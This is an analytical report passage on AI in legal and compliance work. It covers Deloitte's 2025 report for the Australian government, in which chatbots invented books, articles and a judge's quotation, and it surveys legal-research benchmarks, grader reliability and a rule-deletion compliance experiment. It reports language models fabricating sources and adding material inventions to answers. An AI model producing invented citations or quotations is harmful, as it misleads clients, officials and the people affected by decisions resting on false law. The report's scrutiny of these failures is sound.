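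Averages also combine easy clauses with difficult ones. GPT-4.1 mini scored around 0.9 out of 1 at finding the governing law and the names of the parties, but close to zero for uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property and the notice needed to stop a contract from renewing. If a model missed 1% of 20,000 common clauses and all ten examples of a rare one, its average miss rate would be 210 ÷ 20,010, or 1.05%, so a customer would hardly notice that it never finds the rare clause. One contract in the dataset renews automatically for two years at a time, and a company that overlooked the notice period in a contract like that could have to pay for two more years.

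If every contract should contain the clause, an employee can find the ten misses by reading the ten contracts the model reported as lacking it. But suppose the clause is unwelcome, such as one allowing uncapped liability, and appears in 500 of the company's 5,000 contracts. Even if the model raises no false alarms, the ten misses are among the 4,510 contracts it reported as free of the clause. A random check of 100 of these has only about a 20% chance of including a miss. The company would probably do better to search all 4,510 for words such as "unlimited" near "liability", and have a lawyer read the contracts where a miss would cost the most.

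## Deloitte's compliance report for the Australian government

In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for the Australian government that cited nonexistent books and articles in its footnotes and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The report was published with these errors, even though anyone can check whether a source exists. Deloitte had used language models to complete the footnotes and to shorten a summary of the case. It has since corrected the report and repaid about 22% of its fee, but maintains that the errors do not affect the report's findings.

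The report is about the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and computer system used to penalize unemployed people who do not complete required tasks, for example by suspending their welfare payments. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to compare the system's code with the law and official policy. Deloitte delivered a Statement of Assurance on 18 June 2025 and a longer final report on 4 July.

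### Nonexistent books and a misquoted judge

Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors. On 22 August 2025 a journalist from the Australian Financial Review sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of suspect sources. Deloitte proposed replacements the same evening, according to emails and letters the department released under freedom-of-information law. The last two rows of this table come from the newspaper's own account, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025).

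| Source in the July report | What exists | What Deloitte did |
|---|---|---|
| A 2021 book by Lisa Burton Crawford on the welfare agency Centrelink, cited six times | No such book | Proposed the same chapter, which she wrote with two others, in all six places |
| A 2021 book by Burton Crawford on administrative discretion | No such book, though she published one on the Australian constitution in 2017 | Proposed a 2020 collection that she co-edited |
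| A 2012 article by Carolyn Adams on lessons from social security | No such article | Proposed her 2014 article on the information commissioner's office and a paper by two other authors |
| A 2024 article by Terry Carney | An article with a different title in the same journal issue | Corrected the title |
| A paper by Björn Regnell | No such paper | Deleted the references |
| A quotation from the judge in Amato v Commonwealth | No such passage | Deleted the quotation |

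Amato was a leading case on robodebt, an automated scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts. Deloitte's report quoted "Justice Davis" as saying, in paragraphs 25 and 26 of Amato, that the decision-maker must be satisfied on the evidence that a debt is owed. The judge's name is Davies, and her orders have no paragraph 25 or 26. In three places the report gave Amato a citation number that belongs to an unrelated migration case, so a reader who only checked that the number existed would have found a real judgment.

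The department's files include a line-by-line check of the references, apparently by its own staff. Of about 140 entries for the final report, the checker marked 46 for review. Many of these had small faults, such as a wrong report number, but about half cited sources that the checker could not find or that did not exist. One was a 2014 speech by "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry", a name that seems to combine those of a Justice Perry and a Dr Natalie Cujes. Another was a range of sections, 42UC to 42UO, that the Social Security (Administration) Act does not contain.

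Two web addresses in the footnotes end with the site's name repeated, followed by "+2" or "+10". These endings look like the source labels that ChatGPT adds to answers from the web. If they are, somebody used a chatbot to find sources and not only to format a finished list. The checker marked one of these two footnotes as accurate.

### What Deloitte disclosed, and when

Deloitte's first response did not mention AI. The statement it prepared for the press on 22 August said that "a few titles did not fully match" their sources, and its letter to the department said the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the journalist asked about the judge's quotation, which was in the body of the report.

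On 2 September Deloitte gave a fuller account in a letter to the government's procurement authority, the Department of Finance, which later released it. Deloitte described two uses of AI. The employment department had agreed to the use of a tool based on OpenAI's models that helped analyze the system's code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's team had also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own tool, to shorten a prepared summary of Amato and to complete and format the citations. Deloitte confirmed that generative AI had caused the citation errors.

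The letter also said that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations knew the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, disputed this on 8 September in a reply that the department released. She wrote that Deloitte had apologized for poorly transcribed references but had never told the department that AI was responsible.

The corrected report appeared on the department's website on 3 October, the Friday before a long weekend in much of Australia. It included a new disclosure about AI, but according to Deloitte's list of changes, this covered only the code-analysis tool, not the tools Deloitte had blamed for the errors. The department's notice described "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Tadros and Karp counted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes that had been deleted. Deloitte's chief risk officer had directed what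 the firm called a comprehensive review, but the department published a third version on 3 February 2026. According to the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* page, this was "to address identified corrections".

### Why the checks before publication failed

Deloitte had trained its team to compare AI output with the source materials. According to the letter to Finance, staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors. Joanne Gorton, the chief executive of Deloitte Australia, wrote in an apology of 14 October 2025 that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both statements could be true if staff checked how the citations looked but did not open the sources. The team had told the model to follow a style guide, so an invented citation would usually pass a format check.

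The team could have found many of these errors without looking up the sources. Deloitte says it gave the model a complete list of sources, so anyone who compared the finished footnotes with that list should have noticed a book that was not on it. The model had also worked from a prepared summary of Amato. Comparing that summary with the model's version would have exposed the false quotation, unless the summary already contained it.

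The employment department also checked the draft. On 1 July an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 faults, nine concerning broken web links and three concerning page numbers. The official had evidently tested links as far as footnote 138, but the citations of Burton Crawford's supposed books had no links, so the check missed them. The schedule left little time for a more thorough check, since the department had to send its comments by the end of 2 July and Deloitte had one day to deal with them. Deloitte had not told the department that it had used a language model on the footnotes.

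About one entry in six was untraceable, so even a small random check would probably have found one. Someone who looked up ten entries at random would have had a better than 80% chance of doing so.

### Whether the findings can stand

A spokesman for the employment department told Tadros and Karp that "the substance of the independent review is retained" and that the recommendations had not changed. Deloitte's corrected *Statement of Assurance* (2025) says that the updates "in no way impact or affect" its findings. The department had been less confident in private, and Rishniw had warned in a letter that the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility" of the analysis. Rudge said that nobody could trust the recommendations, because an AI had done the core analysis.

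The timing supports Deloitte, because if its staff had finished the analysis before they gave the footnotes to a chatbot, the findings cannot have come from books the chatbot invented. The findings would rest on what the staff had read and examined earlier, and correcting the footnotes would restore the link to that evidence.

This argument is strongest for the findings about the computer system. Both versions of the report describe poor documentation and undetected defects in the system. The evidence for both problems comes from the code, the department's records and interviews with its staff, and would be the same if the report cited no academic literature.

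A finding that the system breaks the law combines a claim about what the system does with a claim about what the law requires, so it needs support for both. For example, a report might say that the software suspends payments without considering a person's reasons, and that section 42UC requires an official to consider them. If there is no section 42UC, the first claim may be correct, but the conclusion that the software breaks the law has no support. It could still be true, since another section may impose the same duty, but somebody would have to find that section. Similarly, the invented quotation from Amato may well describe the law correctly, but it gives a reader no reason to think so.

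Deloitte's replacements also suggest that some claims never had a specific source. The Carney footnotes look like a real citation with a garbled title, which Deloitte corrected. But the report had cited a nonexistent book on Centrelink six times, at page numbers from 45 to 125, and Deloitte proposed replacing all six citations with the same chapter, without page numbers. It proposed replacing the Adams article on social security with one about the structure of the information commissioner's office, introduced by "Cf", which only invites a comparison. These two replacements look chosen afterwards to fit existing sentences. Rudge noticed the same pattern in the corrected report, where several new references sometimes replaced one fake. He concluded that the original claim "wasn't based on any one particular evidentiary source", as quoted in Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after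 using AI to write $440,000 report*.

The problem is most serious where the report relied on literature as evidence. Deloitte's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*, the original Statement of Assurance, lists academic literature among its methods, alongside interviews and comparisons with other agencies. The footnote to that sentence gives the nonexistent book on Centrelink as an example. Deloitte could defend the affected claims by showing which works its staff had read, but a statement that nothing has changed does not show this.

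A real source may also fail to support the claim it is cited for. Deloitte cited Carney's article for a recommendation to build the software from separate modules, but the journalist pointed out that the article criticizes rigid welfare conditions. Deloitte replied that modular software would make room for human assessment. That argument is reasonable, but it is Deloitte's own, and the citation adds little support.

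Rudge also objected to the use of AI for the core analysis. Deloitte blamed the footnote errors on a different task, so they do not prove that the code analysis was wrong. However, Deloitte said in its letter that staff reviewed the output of both tasks and did not catch every error. A misread line of code is harder to notice than a nonexistent book, and Deloitte gave no error rate for the code analysis in the letter.

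Independent evidence supports some of the report's broader message. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the agencies had unlawfully cancelled job seekers' income support under one section of the Act. Deloitte's review had also been critical. According to *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report*, by the welfare group ACOSS, the review could not give assurance that the framework operated lawfully. Weak sources do little to undermine that conclusion, because a review that lacks good evidence cannot give assurance either. The government had paused parts of the framework over unlawful cancellations and planned to restart it in stages from 26 October 2026, according to People Matters' *Australia to restart targeted compliance framework from October 2026*. But the Ombudsman's finding cannot justify Deloitte's detailed recommendations for redesigning the system.

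### What the refund covered

Rishniw demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11. She said the payment had depended on a final report of professional quality, and that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte repaid the instalment and kept the rest of the fee, roughly A$342,000.

The size of the refund therefore depended on the payment schedule, not on the harm. If the last instalment had been half the fee, the same errors would have cost Deloitte more than twice as much. One advantage of this remedy is that the department did not have to prove any loss. But the refund was not calculated to cover the time officials spent checking references, and it would not compensate a job seeker whose payments stopped because an agency had relied on invented law. Recovering such losses would require a claim in contract or negligence.

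In December 2025 officials told a Senate committee that they could seek more money from Deloitte if it had breached the government's supplier code of conduct, according to the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). The Department of Finance was still investigating then, and does not appear to have announced a result by early December 2026. The same article reported that the partner responsible for the report was leaving the firm.

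### Changes to government contracts

The Department of Finance learned of the errors from the press, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). Government contracts require suppliers to report "significant events", but Deloitte told the department it did not consider the errors serious enough to count. The department then wrote to every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year to ask about the quality of its work. It also began reviewing Deloitte's place on a list of approved suppliers, as Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported.

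According to the law firm Mallesons, the government already had model contract clauses that require a supplier to get written approval before using AI. *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement* (Dawson, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) says that agencies did not have to use them. In November 2025 the government announced further clauses in a plan for AI in the public service. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright says these would require firms on two government consulting panels to declare any planned use of AI when they quote for work. They would also make clear that consultants remain responsible for what they deliver, whether or not they used AI.

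Deloitte won its contract through one of those panels, so the new declaration would have applied to it. But its team used the chatbots on the footnotes only at the end of the project, and a declaration submitted with its quote could easily have left that out. The clause on responsibility would make it harder for a consultant to blame the tool, although Deloitte had accepted responsibility without it. As the law firms describe them, none of these clauses requires anyone to look up a report's sources before publication.

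Some of the government's wider measures against poor suppliers would probably not have covered this contract. The Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026) describes a proposed register of suppliers with confirmed serious underperformance, which officials could consult before hiring. The draft policy applies to digital contracts that are worth more than A$4 million or that the government considers strategically significant. Finance also publishes breaches of the supplier code twice a year, but only for consulting contracts of at least A$2 million, more than four times the value of Deloitte's contract.

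## Two tests of answering questions about regulations

The chatbots that invented Deloitte's sources were only meant to shorten a summary and finish some footnotes, but a company that asks a model what a regulation requires relies on it for the answer itself. Two tests from 2026 measured how often such answers are right. In Vals AI's test, the best of 13 models gave fully correct answers to 43% of questions about American law. In a test by the German company regenold, the best systems gave fully correct answers to about 90% of questions about the European Union's AI Act. Much of the difference comes from how many points an answer had to include to count as correct.

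### How Legal Research Bench works

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 413 questions that fifteen practicing attorneys wrote and reviewed, spending about four hours on each question. In one published example, a Virginia trucking company leases two refrigerated trailers whose compressors fail after four months. The manufacturer goes bankrupt and stops honoring its warranty. The trucking company wants to know whether it can stop paying the finance company that owns the trailers.

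Each question has a checklist of criteria, 9.4 on average, that the attorneys considered necessary for a correct answer. Each criterion is worth one to three points, and at least one three-point criterion covers the central conclusion. The main result is the all-pass score, the share of answers that meet every criterion. An answer also fails if a cited web address is invalid or leads to something other than the authority claimed. Drozdov and colleagues separately report partial credit, the share of available points that a model earned.

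Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 both failed the trailer question. Claude cited eight genuine authorities but missed one of the 12 criteria, while Kimi met all 12 but cited no authority.

The models, all released between February and June 2026, could search the web and a database of court decisions, read pages, and query the documents they had collected. They had up to three hours per question. Drozdov and colleagues also ran each model once without tools.

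| | Claude Opus 4.8 (best) | Average of 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| All-pass score with tools | 42.9% | 27.2% |
| Partial credit with tools | 85.4% | 78.8% |
| All-pass score without tools | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Partial credit without tools | 63.0% | 53.2% |

The models did worse without tools, which shows that they need access to the law. To show that an answer depends on the particular rule it cites, researchers would have to remove that rule and ask the question again.

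Models averaged an all-pass score of 32.2% on administrative and regulatory questions, compared with 44.2% on health law and 14.9% on family law. They did worse when they had to reconcile several authorities, averaging 20.4% on those questions and 29.9% on the rest. The warehouse manager's question about reporting an accident is this kind of question. Searching more did not reliably improve scores. Kimi K2.6 made 112 tool calls per question, about four times as many as Claude Opus 4.8, and scored 15.5%.

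### What the failed answers lacked

On average across the 13 models, 29.5% of answers missed at least one three-point criterion. Another 4.3% met every criterion and failed only on their sources. About 39% missed only lower-weighted criteria, which often required a specific statute or controlling authority.

Only 31.5% of answers met every criterion, and about one in seven of those (4.3% of all answers) then failed the check on sources. Some of these failures may be due to invented passages, but a mistyped web address or a missing citation also fails the check.

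Drozdov and colleagues cite *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), in which Varun Magesh and colleagues found that commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. The study first appeared in 2024, so the products it describes are old by now. Its rates also can't be compared with all-pass scores, because an answer can leave out half of the relevant law without containing a false statement.

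### Why 85% partial credit becomes a 43% all-pass score

Small chances of error compound, as in the earlier example of a task with 20 requirements. The questions had an average of 9.4 criteria each. A model that met each criterion independently 90% of the time would give a complete answer to 39% of questions with nine criteria and 35% of those with ten.

Claude Opus 4.8's mistakes were concentrated in certain questions. If its errors had been independent, its 85.4% partial credit would have implied an all-pass score of about 23%, roughly half of what it achieved. On the questions it failed, it lost about a quarter of the points on average, equivalent to two or three criteria out of nine or ten.

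Across the 13 models, the all-pass score was also lower on questions with longer checklists, at 15.2% for those with 13 or more criteria compared with 41.8% for those with six or fewer. Questions with longer checklists may be harder, but each extra criterion also gives a model another chance to fail.

### Newer models and Harvey's benchmark

Scores have risen since the paper's tests. Zhang and colleagues report that the best all-pass score rose from 48% in July 2026 to 55% in October. Gemini 4 Carbon led the online leaderboard, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), on 5 November with 55.8%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 Max, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 55.3% each. The leaderboard uses only 208 of the 413 questions, so the gap between first and second place is one question. Muse Spark cost $0.59 per question, while Claude Fable cost $23.06 for the same score.

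On the leaderboard's 66 administrative and regulatory questions, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, was fully correct on 69.7%. The average over all 91 models was 39.9%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked only joint eleventh overall, so a company choosing a model for regulatory questions should look at the scores for that category.

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark applies the same all-or-nothing rule to longer assignments. A model receives a client's files and a short instruction, such as to find the contracts that a planned takeover would affect and write a report on the risks. The median task in the public set has 57 criteria.

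Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra report in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (2026) that the best model in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, fully completed 7.1% of the private test tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that the best result had reached about 25% by October, although Vals AI ran that test and Harvey ran the one in May. Harvey later removed 17 criteria that no model could satisfy, and Vals AI ran every model again. Gemini 4 Argon was first on the revised test on 19 November, with 27.1% (Vals AI, *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, 2026). Vals AI warns against comparing this with results from the earlier version.

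Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the individual criteria in that test. If each task had 57 independent criteria, a model would have to meet 98.8% of them to complete half of all tasks. Meeting more criteria on average can also do little to increase the number of tasks completed. In *Parthenon Law*, Geng and Liu (2026) ran all 1,251 public tasks, and the best standard system met 82.8% of the criteria and completed 11.8% of the tasks. When they added their own software for checking drafts against the source documents, the share of criteria met rose to 90.2%, but the share of tasks completed rose only to 12.0%.

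### The EU AI Act challenge

In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) ran a challenge to test whether assistants built for regulatory work answer questions about a single law better than general ones. All three work for regenold, which paid for the challenge. They invited about 50 companies, universities and individuals, and four companies and one university laboratory entered. The entrants did not see the 110 questions beforehand.

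Three general systems served as baselines: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with web search, GPT-5.5 with software that retrieved five excerpts from the Act for each question, and a search product whose maker the paper does not name.

Each system answered the questions in two modes. In easy mode it received only the question. In hard mode it first received a prepared conversation about the Act, then the question. After it answered, a simulated user replied, "I don't think this is correct. Perhaps your answer contains hallucinations," and asked the question again. The user objected whether or not the first answer was right, and only the second answer counted.

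In this table, a fully correct answer meets all of its criteria. The last two columns give the average share of expected references that a system cited with the correct subdivision of an article or annex.

| System | Fully correct, easy | Fully correct, hard | References, easy | References, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharos Labs | 89.1% | 86.4% | 93.9% | 95.4% |
| Ansvar AI | 90.3% | 87.0% | 95.7% | 93.5% |
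| GPT-5.5 with excerpts (baseline) | 89.4% | 89.1% | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search (baseline) | 89.1% | 84.8% | 89.7% | 82.3% |
| Antifragile AI | 81.2% | 80.0% | 70.8% | 72.2% |
| Unnamed search product (baseline) | 70.9% | 76.7% | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Anonymous company | 80.6% | 85.2% | 67.7% | 61.6% |
| Anonymous university laboratory | 62.7% | 61.8% | 66.0% | 51.3% |

Only Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI beat all three baselines in both modes on the overall score, which combines eight measures, including brevity, speed and tone. GPT-5.5 with excerpts gave about as many fully correct answers as they did in easy mode and two or three more in hard mode. The two specialists were better at references, and Pharos Labs cited few articles that the question did not call for. A company that bought either product would mainly be paying for shorter answers with more precise references, which has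 some value because someone has to look the references up.

The user's objection hurt scores less than Virgolin and colleagues had expected. GPT-5.5 with web search lost about four points, but the unnamed search product gained six and the anonymous company gained nearly five. The researchers suggest that when the first answer is poor, the objection prompts the system to improve it.

These are net changes, however. Pharos Labs was correct on three fewer questions in hard mode, which could mean it abandoned three correct answers, or abandoned ten and corrected seven wrong ones. The objection was also vague. A real manager would more likely press for a particular answer, for instance that the rule can't apply to such a small company, and the challenge did not test whether the assistants would give in to that.

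The Act changed during the challenge. The questions were based on the Act as it stood on 1 May 2026, but amendments with new deadlines took effect on 27 July, and testing continued until about mid-August. A system that searched the web and correctly reported a new deadline could have lost points for it.

Short checklists account for much of the gap between these results and Vals AI's. The AI Act questions had only about 2.6 criteria on average. In easy mode, GPT-5.5 with excerpts met 95.4% of the individual criteria. At that rate, it would meet all the criteria on a checklist of 9.4 independent criteria only 64% of the time. The rest of the gap is probably because the assistants had to find their answers in one regulation rather than in all of American law.

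### Whether all-pass scoring is too strict

In *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) defend the all-or-nothing rule with the example of a report that identifies eight of ten risks in a takeover. They write that such a report "is not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete", because a missing risk could change the terms of the deal.

Whether this holds for a regulatory question depends on which point is missing. A checklist for the warehouse manager's question might have four criteria, including the federal time limit for reporting a death and the Californian rule. Leaving out the limit for deaths doesn't affect this manager, because the employee is alive. But if the warehouse is in Fresno and the answer leaves out the Californian rule, the company may report the accident too late. Both answers earn 75% partial credit if the criteria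 have equal weight, and both fail under all-pass scoring. The share of answers that contain every central element is a useful measure between these two, and it was about 70% in Drozdov and colleagues' test.

All-pass scoring also means that a single faulty criterion can make a whole task impossible to pass. The 17 criteria that Harvey removed could have done this to up to 17 of the 120 private tasks. In the AI Act challenge, two of the most frequently failed questions asked whether a system that does certain supporting work for a high-risk use is itself high-risk. Only a clear "no" met the checklist, so "not necessarily" failed. Virgolin and colleagues concede that this may partly reflect the question writer's preference. "Not necessarily" seems the better answer, because the Act's exception for supporting work does not apply to systems that profile people, as stated in the challenge's own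 prepared conversation for hard mode.

Some legal questions also have more than one defensible answer. Drozdov and colleagues avoided these by choosing questions on which attorneys could agree. In *SoK*, Nagl (2026) surveyed research on grading legal answers and found no test of whether model graders accept a well-argued answer that differs from the reference answer.

The scoring is too lenient in one respect, because a checklist of required points does not penalize false statements that a model adds. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss these. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* addresses the problem by giving no credit for work that contains a material invention. The best system, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, scored 20.8% under this rule. Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, more than Astra for Law, but scored 8.9% because it averaged 1.68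 material inventions per task.

The all-pass score, ideally combined with a check for invented content, is the more relevant of the two for a company that acts on answers without further review. A lawyer who edits a draft can use a partly correct answer but still has to find what is missing, and the answer's style will not help with that. In the AI Act challenge, 99.2% of the judgments on tone were favorable, even though the weakest entrant got more than a third of the questions wrong.

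### No lawyers to compare with

Neither team asked lawyers to answer the same questions under the same conditions, so the 43% can't show that models do worse than people. Drozdov and colleagues report a "human" result, but it measures how often attorneys agreed with one another when grading. A lawyer with a 95% chance of meeting each of 9.4 independent criteria would have an all-pass score of 62%, so the models should probably be compared with a human score well below 100%.

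An earlier Vals AI study, from October 2025, did include lawyers. The AI products matched or exceeded the lawyers' accuracy in legal research, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The study used a different set of 200 questions and compared ChatGPT with three specialist products. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that none of the market leaders took part.

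Vals AI could fill the gap by having attorneys who had not seen the questions answer 100 of them, with the same tools and a three-hour limit per question. This would take at most 300 hours, compared with the about 1,650 hours that the authors and reviewers spent building the benchmark.

### Models as graders

In both tests, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, decided whether each answer met its criteria. To check its grading, Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys grade 341 criteria from 45 answers. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of the attorneys on 87.4% of the criteria, while pairs of attorneys agreed with each other on 83.4%.

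Vals AI concludes that the model is closer to the majority than any single reviewer is, but these figures do not support that. The majority view of three attorneys is less variable than one colleague's opinion. If pairs of attorneys agree 83.4% of the time, each attorney must agree with the majority about 92% of the time on average, counting their own vote as part of it. GPT-5.4 may be about as reliable as an attorney at this task, but there is no good evidence that it is better.

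Small grading errors could badly distort an all-pass score. GPT-5.4 wrongly failed about one in ten of the criteria that the attorneys considered met. If such errors were independent, a perfect answer with 9.4 criteria would pass only 36% of the time. But GPT-5.4's overall verdict matched the attorneys' majority verdict on 39 of the 45 answers, so the errors evidently cluster in a few answers. The sample is small, though, and the 95% confidence interval for that agreement is about 74% to 94%.

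Virgolin and colleagues had a person review 50 of GPT-5.4's judgments, and the reviewer agreed with every one. Only 35 of these concerned correctness, and finding no errors in 35 judgments is consistent with an error rate of up to 8%. The reviewer checked only whether GPT-5.4 had applied the criteria properly, so the review would not reveal a faulty criterion, such as the demand for a clear "no".

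Human graders are also an imperfect standard. Nagl describes an experiment in which 15 or 16 examiners each graded the same 15 German law exams. On average, the highest and lowest grades for an exam were 6.5 points apart on an 18-point scale. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini gave almost exactly the same average score as human reviewers, although the reviewers often disagreed about individual answers.

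Model graders seem to be too strict more often than too generous. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on questions about statutes, the model grader wrongly failed 10.8% of answers and wrongly passed 0.9%. It often rejected answers that were accurate but less specific than the reference answer. GPT-5.4 was also slightly stricter than the attorneys overall, so Drozdov and colleagues consider their all-pass scores slightly conservative.

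## An experiment that deletes the rule from a compliance check

A model that judges a compliance case correctly may have applied the rule it was given, or it may have recognized the situation from its training. Accuracy scores such as Vals AI's 43% don't distinguish between the two. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether an organization had complied with a rule, then deleted the rule and asked again. The verdict changed in only about 5% of cases, and four of the models were right about 90% of the time with or without the rule. Most of the cases were evidently easy to judge without it, so the result casts doubt on accuracy tests as much as on the models.

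### Deleting, swapping and reversing a rule

The experiment used 3,946 cases from 20 areas, including data protection, money laundering, AI safety and the policies of platforms such as Reddit. The researchers took up to 200 cases from each area, half of them compliant where possible. Each prompt contained a rule, a description of the case and a question about whether the two were consistent. The model had to answer with only "Compliant" or "Non-compliant".

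The researchers then changed the rule in three ways and left the case unchanged. They deleted the rule, replaced it with one from another area, or reversed it by turning "must" and "shall" into "must not" and "shall not". Only about a quarter of the cases had a rule containing "must" or "shall", so the reversal covers far fewer cases than the other two changes.

Output Compliance Sensitivity is the number of verdicts that changed divided by the number of cases tested. Even a model that followed the rule strictly would not score 100% on every change to the rule. A case that violates a privacy rule does not violate an unrelated rule on electronic money, so a swap should turn "Non-compliant" into "Compliant". Compliant cases should stay compliant, so a swap should change about half of all verdicts. A reversal should change nearly all of them if the reversed duty decides the case. Deletion has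 no correct result, because the prompt gave the model no way to reply that the rule was missing.

The cases come from the dataset in *OmniCompliance-100K* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026). The paper prints one example in full that was probably in the experiment, because Sadhu and colleagues used all 146 cases they had on discrimination in American education. The rule prohibits excluding anyone, on the basis of sex, from an education program that receives federal money. The University of Kentucky dismissed a student from an athletic training program after she told her supervisors that she was pregnant, and the dataset labels this a violation.

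Without the rule, a model can still guess the answer because the description mentions that the student reported discrimination. If a rule on electronic money replaced it, the literal answer would be that the university complied. Reversing the rule would produce "No person shall not be excluded", which would literally require the university to exclude everyone. A model could reasonably treat that as a typing error.

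### How often the verdicts changed

Accuracy in this table means agreement with the dataset's labels.

| Model | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it | Changed after deletion | Changed after swap | Changed after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.9% | 91.4% | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.9% | 87.5% | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.3% | 90.7% | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% |
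| Mistral 7B | 90.3% | 91.6% | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 50.0% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

The averages are 5% for deletion, 8% for swaps and 7% for reversals. Leaving out Llama Guard raises them only to 6%, 10% and 9%.

Llama Guard is a safety filter that Meta trained to recognize 14 kinds of harmful content, such as violent crime. Sadhu and colleagues put each rule where the filter expects one of those categories. It labeled the case compliant more than 98% of the time, which is bound to give about 50% accuracy when half the cases are compliant. This is a good reason not to use a content filter as a compliance checker, but it reveals little about products trained for regulatory work. The researchers also attribute the result to the mismatch between the filter and the task.

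### Mostly easy cases

Two of the four general models were slightly more accurate without the rule. Deleting it made 94 of Qwen's correct answers wrong, but the published rates imply that it also corrected about 110 wrong ones. Many of the changed verdicts therefore look like inconsistency on borderline cases.

The models may have managed without the rule because the descriptions contain strong hints. Hu and colleagues had a search agent built on the model Grok-4.1 find real examples for each rule, summarize them and label them. They told it to use neutral words, but the Kentucky story would suggest a violation even in neutral words. In their tests, a model with only three billion parameters scored 88.6%, ahead of Grok-4.1 with 85.6%, so the task seems to require little legal skill.

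Memory is another possible explanation, because deleting the General Data Protection Regulation from a prompt does not remove what the model learned about it in training. A privacy lawyer could also judge many such cases without consulting the text, and that would not mean the lawyer had ignored the law. The experiment cannot show whether the model relied on memory or on hints in the description.

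Sadhu and colleagues added a control for cases where the rule matters. For each model, they selected the cases in which deleting the rule turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Each general model had between 94 and 187 such cases, or 2% to 5% of the total. Swapping the rule in these cases changed the verdict 73% to 78% of the time, and they conclude that models track the rule closely when it makes a difference.

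The control supports only part of that conclusion. A swap also removes the original rule, and the researchers had selected these cases because removing the rule changed the verdict, so a high rate was almost guaranteed. They calculated that unrelated answers would have differed 67% to 72% of the time, and only Llama 3.1 8B was clearly above its chance level.

Reversing a rule is a better test of whether a model follows what the rule requires, because it changes the duty but keeps the subject. Reversal changed just 33% to 52% of the verdicts in these cases. The sample was small, at 31 to 53 cases per model, but the figures suggest that models sometimes respond more to a rule's subject than to its content.

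Llama 3.3 70B depended more on the rule in another task, ContractNLI, in which a model decides whether a confidentiality agreement supports a given statement. The statement served as the rule. The three changes altered 32% of the model's verdicts on average, and its accuracy was 79%. Hints and memory are less useful in this task because it is hard to tell whether a contract supports a statement without reading the statement. On LegalBench, another set of legal tasks, 26% of the verdicts changed, but the model's accuracy was no better than chance, so some of the changes may be guesswork.

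### Short rules, doubtful labels and failed remedies

The standard prompt included only the first 300 characters of each rule, roughly two sentences. If the decisive words came later, the model never received them, just as the VA's tool never received the later pages of a contract. A "must" beyond the cutoff could also have become "must not" without changing the prompt. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that missing text may explain some of the low sensitivity.

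The labels are less reliable than their description as products of regulatory enforcement suggests. One printed example labels a border-surveillance project as complying with the EU's AI Act, although the project ended in 2020 and the Act took effect in 2024. Another labels model documentation as violating a Californian law signed in September 2025, although the company Mistral released the models in 2023 and 2024. Three doctoral students scored 2,220 pairs on whether the rule was relevant to the case, with an average of about 92%, but they did not check whether the verdicts were right.

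The experiment tested five publicly downloadable models from 2024 and no closed commercial ones. In the main test, the models could not reason before answering. A stronger model that works through the rule first might do much better. The measure also counts any change in the verdict as sensitivity, even if the new verdict is legally wrong.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was a prompt that told the model to copy out the most relevant clause before giving its verdict. It did not significantly improve any model's accuracy, and it lowered Qwen's by 2.8 percentage points on the cases where verdicts had seemed least sensitive to the rule. The prompt also supplied the whole rule instead of 300 characters, so the copying instruction was not tested on its own. The second remedy adjusted the numbers inside two Llama models as they ran, pushing them towards or away from the pattern associated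 with compliant cases. No setting produced a significant improvement.

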